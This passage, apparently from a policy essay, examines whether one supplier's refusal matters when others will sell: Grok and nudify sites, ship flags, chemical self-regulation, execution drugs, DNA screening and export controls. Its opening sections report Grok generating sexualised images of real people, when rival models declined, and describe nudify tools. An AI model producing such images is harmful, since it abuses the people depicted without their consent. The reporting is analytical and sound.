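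X limited image generation to some paying users on 8 January. The following week it said that Grok's public account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but users could still generate sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs and invented stories of abuse. Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 five days later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time when given identical or nearly identical prompts. Reuters did not ask for full nudity, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, so the test covers milder pictures than the nudify sites sell.

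Grok's rivals had some commercial reason to follow it. X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history that week, though he didn't mention the images. But the Reuters test showed no sign that OpenAI, Google or Meta had lowered their standards to compete. Governments in four countries had opened investigations by then, which would have discouraged even a company with no objection to the images from copying Grok.

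### Payment firms, hosts and app stores

Nudify sites rely on ordinary companies, any of which could refuse to serve them. Of the 181 sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted, 104 used Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages, and 28 used the hosting company Vercel. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 sites, 53 of which let users sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue does not suggest that these companies knew what they were supporting.

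A few companies host many of these tools, so they seem well placed to restrict them. But if one host refuses, operators can switch to another, just as they can when an AI developer refuses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects them to switch quickly, and concludes that lasting enforcement would probably require several providers to act together.

Payment firms face a similar difficulty. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, asking them to cut off sellers of these tools. Square's name appeared on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe's on 25 and PayPal's on 20, although a name on a page doesn't prove that the company handles the payments. On sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined closely, apparent card payments went through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes the seller harder for a card company to identify. One site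 recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts. These workarounds cost operators money and may put off casual customers, but no published figures show how many customers give up.

App stores have removed some of these tools. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch report, found no apps in the Apple and Google stores made specifically for undressing people, although websites for this were easy to find through Google. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Apple and Google took down 43 face-swapping apps after Indicator reported them.

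These removals don't affect the main ways people reach the websites. Of the visits to the ten largest sites, 52% came from people who went straight there and 25% from unpaid search results. Social media accounted for under 4% and display advertising for under 3%. Advertising may lead to more visits than these figures show, since a person who first finds a site through an advertisement can go straight to it the next time. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during 2025.

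### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned providers from putting an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

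On the first morning, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. The sites' main effort to comply with the law seemed to be a box where users confirm that they have consent. In a test that used a realistic picture of an invented person, none of ten sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six returned a nude for free. Because the person didn't exist, the test can't prove that the sites would break the law with a real photograph, but it suggests that they check very little.

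At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so regulators have to act against the sites or the companies that serve them. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for legal duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain name registrars.

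Their own study links 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, but that count includes more than people whose manipulated images were found. The researchers found such images online for eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside their biography or portrait. Such a page makes abuse easier, but it doesn't show that anyone made an image.

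### How much activity moved and how much stopped

To measure replacement directly, a researcher would need to know how much use fell at the supplier that refused and how much it rose elsewhere as a result. No published study of this market has both figures.

MrDeepFakes, a forum with more than 650,000 users, shut in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew permanently and the forum lost data. The ten nudify sites tracked by Indicator had 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. Visits to Clothoff, a leading site, more than doubled from their average before June. If Clothoff was among the ten, the other nine probably lost visits, so much of its growth may have come from them rather than from the closed forum.

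Nobody has traced where MrDeepFakes members went after the forum closed. The 4% rise is weak evidence of how many moved to nudify sites or elsewhere, because the forum mainly offered finished videos and a community, which nudify sites don't replace. The closure shows that one company's refusal can end a service that depends on years of accumulated material. A nudify site has much less material to lose and can reopen under another name.

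For Grok, researchers have measured only the fall in requests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks or so before 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, so the daily rate in March was at least 95% below its peak. X's restrictions probably caused part of that drop, but the novelty was wearing off and press attention was fading at the same time.

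The people who stopped asking may have lost interest, moved to Grok's private app or gone to a nudify site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, found users sharing links to Grok, Meta AI and dedicated nudify sites, so at least some 4chan users knew of the alternatives. Weekly traffic to nudify sites around 8 January would help show how many people switched, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published only totals and averages for the whole winter.

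The EU ban may allow a better test because it applies only in some countries. In October, 6.3 million of the 38 million visits to the ten leading sites (about 17%) came from the EU. If visits from the EU fall over the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably reducing use. Researchers would still have to account for EU users who make their visits appear to come from elsewhere, and for those who switch to smaller sites or run models on their own computers.

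## What happened in other industries when some suppliers refused

The EU's ban on nudify tools is only days old, so it is too early to say where their users will go. Some suppliers in shipping, chemicals, execution drugs and synthetic DNA also kept to limits that others didn't. Those cases go back much further, and there are enough figures to follow much of what happened next.

### Ship registration

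Every merchant ship flies a country's flag, and that country's law covers its safety, its pollution and its crew's working conditions. The older maritime countries generally registered a ship only if its owner had a real connection with them. After the Second World War, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted foreign owners with low taxes and light rules. Critics call their registries flags of convenience, and the neutral term is open registries.

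In ship registration, the stricter countries lost most of the market to open registries. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, found that open registries' share of world tonnage rose from 42.2% in 1980 to 75.4% in 2019. Under the International Transport Workers' Federation's narrower list of such countries, the share rose from 30.4% to 55.1%.

Some shipowners switched to flags of convenience. Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships month by month and found that the same ship, under the same ultimate owner, was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly one in the 2010s than before 1990. Because the owner stayed the same, this increase can't be explained by business passing to shipping companies that had always used these flags. Switching explains only part of the overall rise, however.

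Shipowners switched to flags of convenience more often when freight rates were low, and this result was statistically significant in three of four tests. Owners who had just lost a ship at sea also became more likely to switch their other ships, but that evidence is weaker and appears only with the narrower list of flags of convenience. Both findings fit Shleifer's theory that owners give up costly standards when money is short.

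Countries with busy ports found another way to enforce standards. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), an agreement between European maritime authorities and Canada, inspectors board foreign ships whatever their flag. They detain ships that fall far below international standards and can ban repeat offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025.

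The inspectors also grade the flags. A flag goes on the White List if its ships' detention rate over three years is clearly below 7%, on the Black List if it is clearly above, and on the Grey List if neither is clear. A White List flag can help a ship qualify as low-risk, and inspectors usually wait two or three years between inspections of a low-risk ship, but only about six months for a high-risk one. Since a delay in port costs a shipowner money, a registry can attract business by being strict enough to stay on the White List. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2005* credits Cyprus and Malta with getting off the Black List through their own efforts and close work with the inspectors.

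| Flag | Detentions per 100 inspections, 2023–2025 | List |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.3 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5.9 | White |
| Tanzania | 28.8 | Black |
| Cameroon | 31.9 | Black |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest registries, with about 45% of the world's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Shipowners have moved most of the fleet to open registries, but its safety has not fallen to the level of the worst flags. An owner can replace a Greek flag with a Liberian one, but a ship carrying goods to Rotterdam still has to meet the standards of a European port, just as a carmaker has to meet California's standards to sell cars there.

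Port inspections have much less influence on a ship that will never need the port again. Nearly all the ships in Vuillemey's sample ended up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers break up old vessels by hand and toxic waste runs into the sea. Owners increasingly sell a ship to a middleman, who gives it a new flag for its last voyage. This happened to 4.9% of the ships broken up in 2000 and 55.2% in 2019. Palau, which registers less than 0.001% of the world fleet, supplied 59.5% of the last-voyage flags in 2019. At the end of 2018 the EU began requiring ships that fly its members' flags to go to approved recycling yards, but an owner can avoid the rule by changing the flag.

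Owners are also hard to hold responsible. About 90% of the companies that own large ships own only one, so the company responsible for an oil spill may have no other assets to compensate victims. Vuillemey found that ships are more likely to change legal owners in the three months after a detention. Inspections thus prompt some owners to distance themselves legally from a bad ship.

Since Western countries capped the price of Russian oil in late 2022, even some open registries have begun to refuse customers. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how some major ones, at the request of the sanctioning governments, removed or rejected tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions. Smaller registries took the business. Gabon had hired a private company from the United Arab Emirates in 2018 to run its registry, which by 2024 was the fastest-growing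 in the world by tonnage. The Paris inspectors can do little about such ships, many of which pass along the European coast without entering a port. Other ships pretend to have a flag. *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports 529 of them in the year to April 2026.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry shows what can happen inside a group that has promised to behave better, although no company in this case refused a customer. Members of the main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a voluntary standard, and more than a thousand smaller companies stayed outside it.

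The members had a common reason to act. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company therefore suffered for its competitors' accidents, as in Baland and Ferroni's model, where customers judge firms by their average.

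In 1989 the association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than a hundred practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but left the amount to each company, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

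King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Participation grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Since these were mostly large companies, they owned about a third of the plants.

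A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They divided by the size of the spill that companies must report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry and a given year, would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference:

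relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, to measure whether the company was cleaner or dirtier than its peers. They could then see whether members' scores improved faster than other companies'.

King and Lenox found that members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer significant, but few companies joined or left in those years, so this comparison is weak. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members down, and more confident that it had not sped them up.

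Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it, in which case the association's promise changed those companies' behaviour more than its members'.

King and Lenox give two explanations for the members' poor record. One is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide join because they gain the most from a respectable label. In 1990 the members did emit more than other companies of their size and type. The other is moral hazard, in which a company adopts the codes on paper but avoids the expense of following them. Outsiders could not tell which companies had done this, and the association had no penalty it was willing to use. American competition law also limits how far an industry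 may punish its own members.

The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. Most of the companies that took part in 1990 did so because their association required every member to adopt the programme. Companies that joined later were much like existing members, and King and Lenox found no rush of heavy polluters to join. The lack of penalties better explains why members then failed to improve faster. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the study did not measure accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered.

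By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a single management system and added compulsory security measures checked by outsiders, its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He writes that the programmes that work have impartial checks on compliance and some outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the stricter version of Responsible Care reduced pollution.

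### Drugs for executions

In 2010 most American executions began with an injection of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Hospira, its only approved American manufacturer, had told prison authorities that it objected to this use. It stopped making the drug in January 2011, because it had planned to move production to Italy and the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Some states had already begun buying thiopental from a London wholesaler, but Britain then restricted exports. Others switched to pentobarbital, a related drug.

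Lundbeck, the Danish company that sold injectable pentobarbital, could not keep the drug out of executions just by refusing to sell to prisons, because prisons could buy it from wholesalers. In July 2011 it began sending every order through one distributor. The distributor rejected orders from prisons in states that carried out executions, and other buyers had to sign a promise not to resell the drug. That December the EU began requiring official permission for exports of thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs.

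These controls put some pressure on states by threatening the supply of drugs they needed for other purposes. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic that came mostly from Europe. The governor called off the execution after doctors and manufacturers warned that the EU might restrict propofol too, which would have left hospitals short. By May 2016, when Pfizer announced its own restrictions, every approved manufacturer of the drugs then used in executions had barred their sale for that purpose.

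States then turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. The United States has thousands of them. Texas obtained pentobarbital from one near Houston in 2013. When the pharmacy's name became public, its owner asked for the drug back, saying he had expected the state to keep his role quiet. Texas refused, and in 2015 it passed a law to keep suppliers' names secret. Georgia had passed a similar law in 2013.

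South Carolina provides the clearest evidence that secrecy mattered to these suppliers. The state had not executed anyone since May 2011 because it had no drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, obtained pentobarbital by that September after more than 1,300 inquiries, and resumed executions a year later. At least one supplier was apparently willing to sell only if it stayed anonymous.

Other states switched to different drugs, or to nitrogen gas or firing squads, which drug companies cannot block. Florida began using the sedative midazolam in 2013 and replaced it with another drug in 2017. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana used nitrogen in 2025, ending a 15-year gap in executions caused by a lack of drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. South Carolina has used a firing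 squad as well as pentobarbital.

The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) gives these figures for the whole country:

| Period | Executions in each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 53, 42, 37, 52, 46 | 46.0 |
| 2011–2015 | 43, 43, 39, 35, 28 | 37.6 |
| 2016–2020 | 20, 23, 25, 22, 17 | 21.4 |
| 2021–2025 | 11, 18, 24, 25, 47 | 25.0 |

There were 12 more executions by 14 May 2026, and in early September Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) described the year as behind the pace of 2025.

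Executions fell by more than half from 2010 to 2016, but the manufacturers probably didn't cause all of that drop. Executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, while the drugs were easy to get. Courts were also sentencing far fewer people to death. New death sentences fell from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025.

A rough calculation gives a range for the refusals' effect on executions. There were 420 executions between 2011 and 2025. If executions had kept falling at their average rate from 1999 to 2010, about 6.6% a year, there would have been about 416, which implies that the refusals prevented none over the whole period. This probably understates the effect, because 1999 had the most executions of any year since they resumed in 1977, and starting from that peak makes the earlier decline look steep. If executions had stayed at the 2010 level, there would have been 690,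 or 270 more than the actual number. That difference reflects everything that reduced executions in those years, including the fall in death sentences as well as the refusals.

The timing of executions is more informative than the total. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 30 executions in 2016, rather than 20, and 16 in 2025, rather than 47. Florida carried out 19 of the 47. It never had a long drug shortage, so its surge depended mainly on how many death warrants its governor signed. The overall pattern is consistent with suppliers' refusal delaying many executions, especially between 2014 and 2023, in states that later found a substitute.

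A ten-year delay can become permanent, because some prisoners died of other causes or won appeals while they waited. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. Death Penalty Focus' *The US is on track to execute more people this year* notes that the state's governor, Mike DeWine, feared drug companies would stop selling medicines to the state for its patients, and that as of 2025 he was waiting for the legislature to choose another method. Here the suppliers could threaten the government's other purchases, which is the reverse of what happened to Anthropic.

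Scarcity also hurried some executions. In 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight in eleven days because its midazolam was about to expire. Courts stopped four, and the other four went ahead.

The substitute drugs may have caused more suffering than the ones they replaced. In 2014 Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona, both after injections that included midazolam. Defenders of the death penalty blamed the companies and campaigners who had made the older drugs unavailable. Opponents replied that states were responsible for using drugs they had not properly tested. Both the refusals and the states' decisions could have contributed to the prolonged deaths. If the substitutes do cause more suffering, a refusal has to prevent or delay enough executions to outweigh it. Similarly, Alder's refusal does more harm than good if Birch's calls are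 sufficiently worse.

Whether the refusals succeeded also depends on what the companies wanted. Several said only that their medicines existed to save lives and should not be used to kill. By that standard they largely succeeded, because their products mostly disappeared from execution chambers. Campaigners who hoped to end executions achieved much less. Executions have also become harder for the public to scrutinize. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) describes new efforts in the first half of 2026 to conceal details of executions, including bans on media witnesses.

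### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. A few sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a group of suppliers called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced voluntary checks in 2009, and the American health department recommended similar ones in 2010. Suppliers that follow them compare each order with known hazards and check that the customer is legitimate.

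Almost all DNA synthesis orders are harmless, so a careful supplier loses few sales by refusing the rest. Its main cost is screening every order. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out that this cost matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $2 an order, for example, it adds 1% to a $200 order but 10% to a $20 one, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge that much less. Legitimate customers may then leave careful suppliers to save money, even though they have no interest in avoiding screening. The market can therefore favour lax suppliers even when hardly anyone wants the dangerous product.

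*Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that an estimated 20% of orders still go unscreened. That figure counts orders, so it doesn't show how many companies outside the consortium screen. Some do, because American guidance and research funders have encouraged them to.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the checks by placing orders in October 2023 and published the results in 2024. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped material that they should have questioned, and only one recognised the hazard and asked for proof of safety approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Twelve of the 13 consortium members shipped, as did 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership made almost no difference in this test. The members may well do better with plainer orders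 or less determined customers, and all the companies have had three years to improve.

The test separates two problems that a count of unscreened orders would combine. Some suppliers don't try to refuse dangerous orders, and most of those that did try failed to recognise one. Persuading every company to join the consortium would have solved only the first problem. Since a customer needs only one supplier to make a mistake, screening has to be extremely reliable. If 38 companies screened independently, each would have to catch 99.7% of dangerous orders for there to be a 90% chance that all of them caught a given one. In practice, companies that use the same screening software will tend to miss the same orders, so better software could help many of them at once.

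Kevin Esvelt, who led the test, blamed governments more than suppliers, many of which were screening at their own expense. A US framework published in April 2024 set out how suppliers should screen and also covered manufacturers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a revised version. As of February 2026, according to ARI, the United States still had no screening requirement that applied to every supplier. Recipients of federal research money had to buy from companies that screen, but the industry had no formal oversight of how well those companies screened. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

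The American rule regulates DNA suppliers through their customers. A supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories has to declare that it screens, much as a ship has to pass inspection before it can unload in Europe. But port inspectors board the ship to check, and a supplier that only declares its compliance is more like the chemical companies that assessed their own. The rule also does not affect suppliers whose customers receive no federal money.

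### Comparing the four industries

Averaging these cases would not give a reliable estimate of how often refusals fail. They are well known partly because people fought over them, and well measured because ports, factories and prisons have to keep records. A refusal that worked because nobody else could supply the product may never have caused a dispute, and the same may be true of one that a competitor made irrelevant within hours. The cases are more useful for finding out which features of a market made a refusal easier or harder to get around.

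| | Suppliers | Ease of entry | Control over resale | Whether suppliers could identify buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship registration | Dozens of countries | Easy: a government can hire a company to run a registry | Little: a struck-off ship can find another flag | Often not: most ships belong to one-ship companies |
| Chemicals | About 1,500 American companies, about a tenth of them members | Slow: a new company needs a plant | Not part of the emissions test | Not relevant: nobody refused customers |
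| Execution drugs | A few approved manufacturers, thousands of pharmacies | Hard for manufacturers, easy for pharmacies | Fairly good after 2011, through contracts | Yes, unless the prison used an intermediary |
| Synthetic DNA | At least 38 companies | Easier with benchtop machines | Little after delivery | Partly: a real scientist may still have a bad purpose |

Conditions for a refusal were most favourable with execution drugs, because the few manufacturers could identify the buyer and controlled resale. Their refusal held for years and failed only when states found other suppliers and methods that needed no drugs. Even when few companies make a product, their refusal can therefore be less secure than it looks, because the customer may be able to get the same result another way.

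Secrecy also affected whether suppliers would sell, which the table doesn't show. The Texas pharmacist wanted his drug back once people knew his name, and South Carolina found a seller once the law protected the seller's identity. A supplier may privately agree to a sale it refuses in public. AI contracts for classified work give developers a similar opportunity, although the press did find out about Google's terms with the Pentagon.

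The shipping and chemical industries differed mainly in who checked compliance. Port inspectors worked for other governments, earned nothing from a ship's registration and could stop it from sailing. The chemical association depended on the companies it was supposed to discipline. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary standard probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety body, which a government regulator backed.

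A developer that keeps its model on its own computers is in some ways better placed than any of these suppliers. It receives every request, as a DNA company receives every order, and it can cut off a customer later, which a drug manufacturer cannot do once the vials have shipped. If it sells through cloud companies or other resellers, it needs contracts like Lundbeck's to know who the final customer is. As with DNA orders, a dangerous request can look like an ordinary one. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of these advantages. It is closer to a company selling benchtop machines, which can build in checks before delivery but may be unable to control what the buyer makes afterwards.

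## Agreements that stop suppliers undercutting one another

When drug manufacturers refused to supply drugs for executions, nothing obliged pharmacies to do the same. In some other trades, suppliers or their governments have agreed on common limits, and a few have agreed on what to do when one of them refuses a customer. Governments made three of the four arrangements below, and companies made the other, which covers nuclear power plants.

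| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members agree not to do | How others notice a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control groups | Governments of supplier countries | Approve a sale that another member has refused, without consulting it first | Intelligence, or the buyer's later conduct | Diplomatic protests |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | More than 40 governments | Let their companies bribe foreign officials | Investigations, informants and reviews by other members | Fines and prison for bribers, public criticism for governments |
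| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | All American operators of nuclear power plants | Run plants below the industry's own standards | Regular inspections | Dearer insurance, pressure from other operators, and perhaps action by the regulator |
| Montreal Protocol | Every country | Make or use ozone-destroying chemicals beyond set limits, or trade them with non-members | Government reports and measurements of the air | Loss of trade, and sometimes of aid |

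### One refused sale, step by step

Governments that export nuclear equipment began to coordinate partly because none wanted to lose sales by being strict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets members sell such equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under international inspection, but it doesn't define the equipment. An exporter that read the treaty narrowly could therefore sell what a stricter one refused. From 1971, fifteen governments met in Vienna to agree on a list of equipment and on export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

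In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which showed that buyers could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including some outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It published its first rules in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. By that time Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment that its weapons programme could use and that the group's rules didn't cover. In 1992 the members extended their controls to these dual-use goods and adopted a no-undercut rule for them.

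Suppose a laboratory wants a vacuum furnace, which can cast metal for ordinary industry or for parts of a bomb.

1. A Swedish manufacturer applies to its government for an export licence. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), officials should consider whether the furnace suits the stated purpose, whether the laboratory has misused earlier purchases, and whether a government has refused it before.
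2. Sweden refuses the licence and sends the other members a denial notice through an electronic system that the United States runs.
3. The laboratory asks an Italian manufacturer for the same furnace. Italian officials find Sweden's notice when they check the application.
4. Italy must consult Sweden before it can approve the sale. Sweden may have intelligence about the laboratory that Italy lacks.
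5. Italy decides. If it still thinks the sale is safe, it can approve it.

The rule therefore allows undercutting, but ensures that a government knows about an earlier refusal and has to discuss it with the government that refused. This helps against the unilateralist's curse, since a government that has underestimated the harm may change its mind. It does much less to restrain a government that understands the danger and still wants the sale.

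The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to be especially cautious about selling the most sensitive nuclear technology to a country when several governments have active denial notices against organisations there.

The Australia Group has a similar rule for materials and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. A member must consult before licensing an export that is "essentially identical" to an export another member has refused, unless the refusal has expired or been withdrawn. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) define "essentially identical" as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with similar specifications and performance, going to the same recipient. Because the definition is narrow, governments don't have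 to consult about every sale of a common chemical. But a buyer may escape the rule by ordering through a new company, unless officials recognise who is behind it.

The rule also exempts refusals of goods that aren't on the group's lists. A member can block such goods under "catch-all" laws if it suspects a link to weapons, but another member may then sell them without consulting anyone.

### Why the Wassenaar version is weaker

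The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a broad range of dual-use technology, including advanced computers. It began in 1996, with Russia as a founding member, as a successor to the West's Cold War controls on trade with the communist bloc.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report the sales they refuse to license, but other members can still approve those sales. If Italy licenses a sale that Sweden refused within the past three years, it only has to tell the other members afterwards, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The goods may therefore arrive before Sweden hears about the sale. This duty to notify applies only to the more sensitive dual-use goods, according to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

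The Wassenaar rule does have one advantage, in that it requires a member to admit undercutting another. In 2002 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group didn't tell each other which exports they had approved, so a government that skipped the consultation might never have been caught. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by the US Congress's auditors, quotes an official who thought sharing approvals was unnecessary because the members were "self-policing". In the repeated-game model, by contrast, a shared refusal is harder to sustain when breaches stay hidden.

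### How well members kept to the rules

GAO found that members never told one another about many of their refusals. In each group, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported one. Some may have had nothing to report, but Australia, France and Japan also discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, which left no formal refusal to report. The United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals, arguing that its reasons for them were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons.

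Notices could also arrive too late. The Nuclear Suppliers Group circulated them in two days on average, but the group that controls missile technology sent them on paper once a month. The head of one group told GAO that a month gave a buyer more than enough time to find another seller. These figures are more than twenty years old, and the groups may have improved since.

The groups could do little about a member that broke the rules openly. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to Indian reactors at Tarapur, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers to allow inspection of all their nuclear sites and India did not. Russia claimed a safety exemption. At a meeting the month before, 32 of the group's 34 members had said the shipment would breach Russia's commitments, and several governments protested afterwards, but Russia delivered the fuel anyway.

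Seven years later the group made its own exception for India. Members could supply India's civilian nuclear sites that were under inspection, in return for commitments such as separating civilian sites from military ones (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Supporters could say that this brought more of India's programme under inspection. Critics could answer that it rewarded the country whose bomb test led to the group's creation, and that other countries would expect the same.

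The groups' rules don't bind governments outside them, such as North Korea, which sold missile technology to Iran. The groups could admit such suppliers in the hope of influencing them, but any member can block a decision, so each new member makes agreement harder. Many developing countries object to the groups, which they see as a club of sellers that denies them useful technology under rules they had no part in writing.

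In the case of computers, a common standard loosened to match one member's practice. Wassenaar members had agreed to control exports of computers above a certain speed. In January 2002 the United States announced that it would let much faster machines go to countries such as China and Russia without individual licences. Other members complained. Eight months later, the group raised its limit to the American level, nearly seven times the old one. Competition for sales may have contributed, but computers were also getting faster so quickly that the old limit was becoming pointless.

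Still, the specialists GAO consulted thought the groups had delayed weapons programmes and made them more expensive. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also helped persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full inspection in exchange for more nuclear trade. GAO cautioned that governments were using other pressure at the same time, so nobody could credit the groups alone.

### The replacement argument in American law

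American companies have long complained that export controls cost them sales and achieve nothing when foreign rivals sell the same goods. Congress addressed this complaint by adding a test of "foreign availability" to the law. By 1988 the law barred the United States from unilaterally keeping national security controls on goods that were available abroad, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

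The regulation that sets out the test was still on the books in June 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company that has been refused a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to submit evidence on four points:

- The buyer's country makes the item or can really get it from another country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
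- The foreign item is of comparable quality, judged by features such as its function, performance and service life.
- The source can supply enough to make the American refusal ineffective.

For a country on the regulation's list of potential adversaries, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little. The company has to show that the refusal no longer serves its purpose, which is often a more useful test than whether rivals would replace every unit it cannot sell. A foreign supplier might replace only 60% of the refused machines and still meet all of an army's needs.

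If the Secretary of Commerce agrees, the government grants the licence or drops the control, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can also keep the control if dropping it would harm national security, but must then actively negotiate with the other supplier's government to end the foreign supply.

This procedure requires more proof than people usually offer when they make the replacement argument. The seller has to produce evidence about a particular item and buyer, and officials check it against intelligence. For most countries outside the list, goods ordinarily don't count as available if a buyer can get them only with a licence from a government that cooperates with American controls, so a supplier that applies the same standard isn't treated as a substitute.

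In 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption software from the foreign-availability test, on the grounds that exporting it could harm the United States even if similar products were available abroad. The Secretary of Commerce may still consider foreign supply when deciding on an encryption licence, but the U.S. Code does not require it.

The procedure is also out of date. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been American allies in NATO since 2004. Congress replaced most of the underlying statute in 2018. The current U.S. Code keeps a milder version of the idea as a statement of policy. Under that policy, controls work best when several countries apply them, and are generally less effective when one country alone applies them to goods widely available elsewhere.

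### What acting alone on bribery cost American companies

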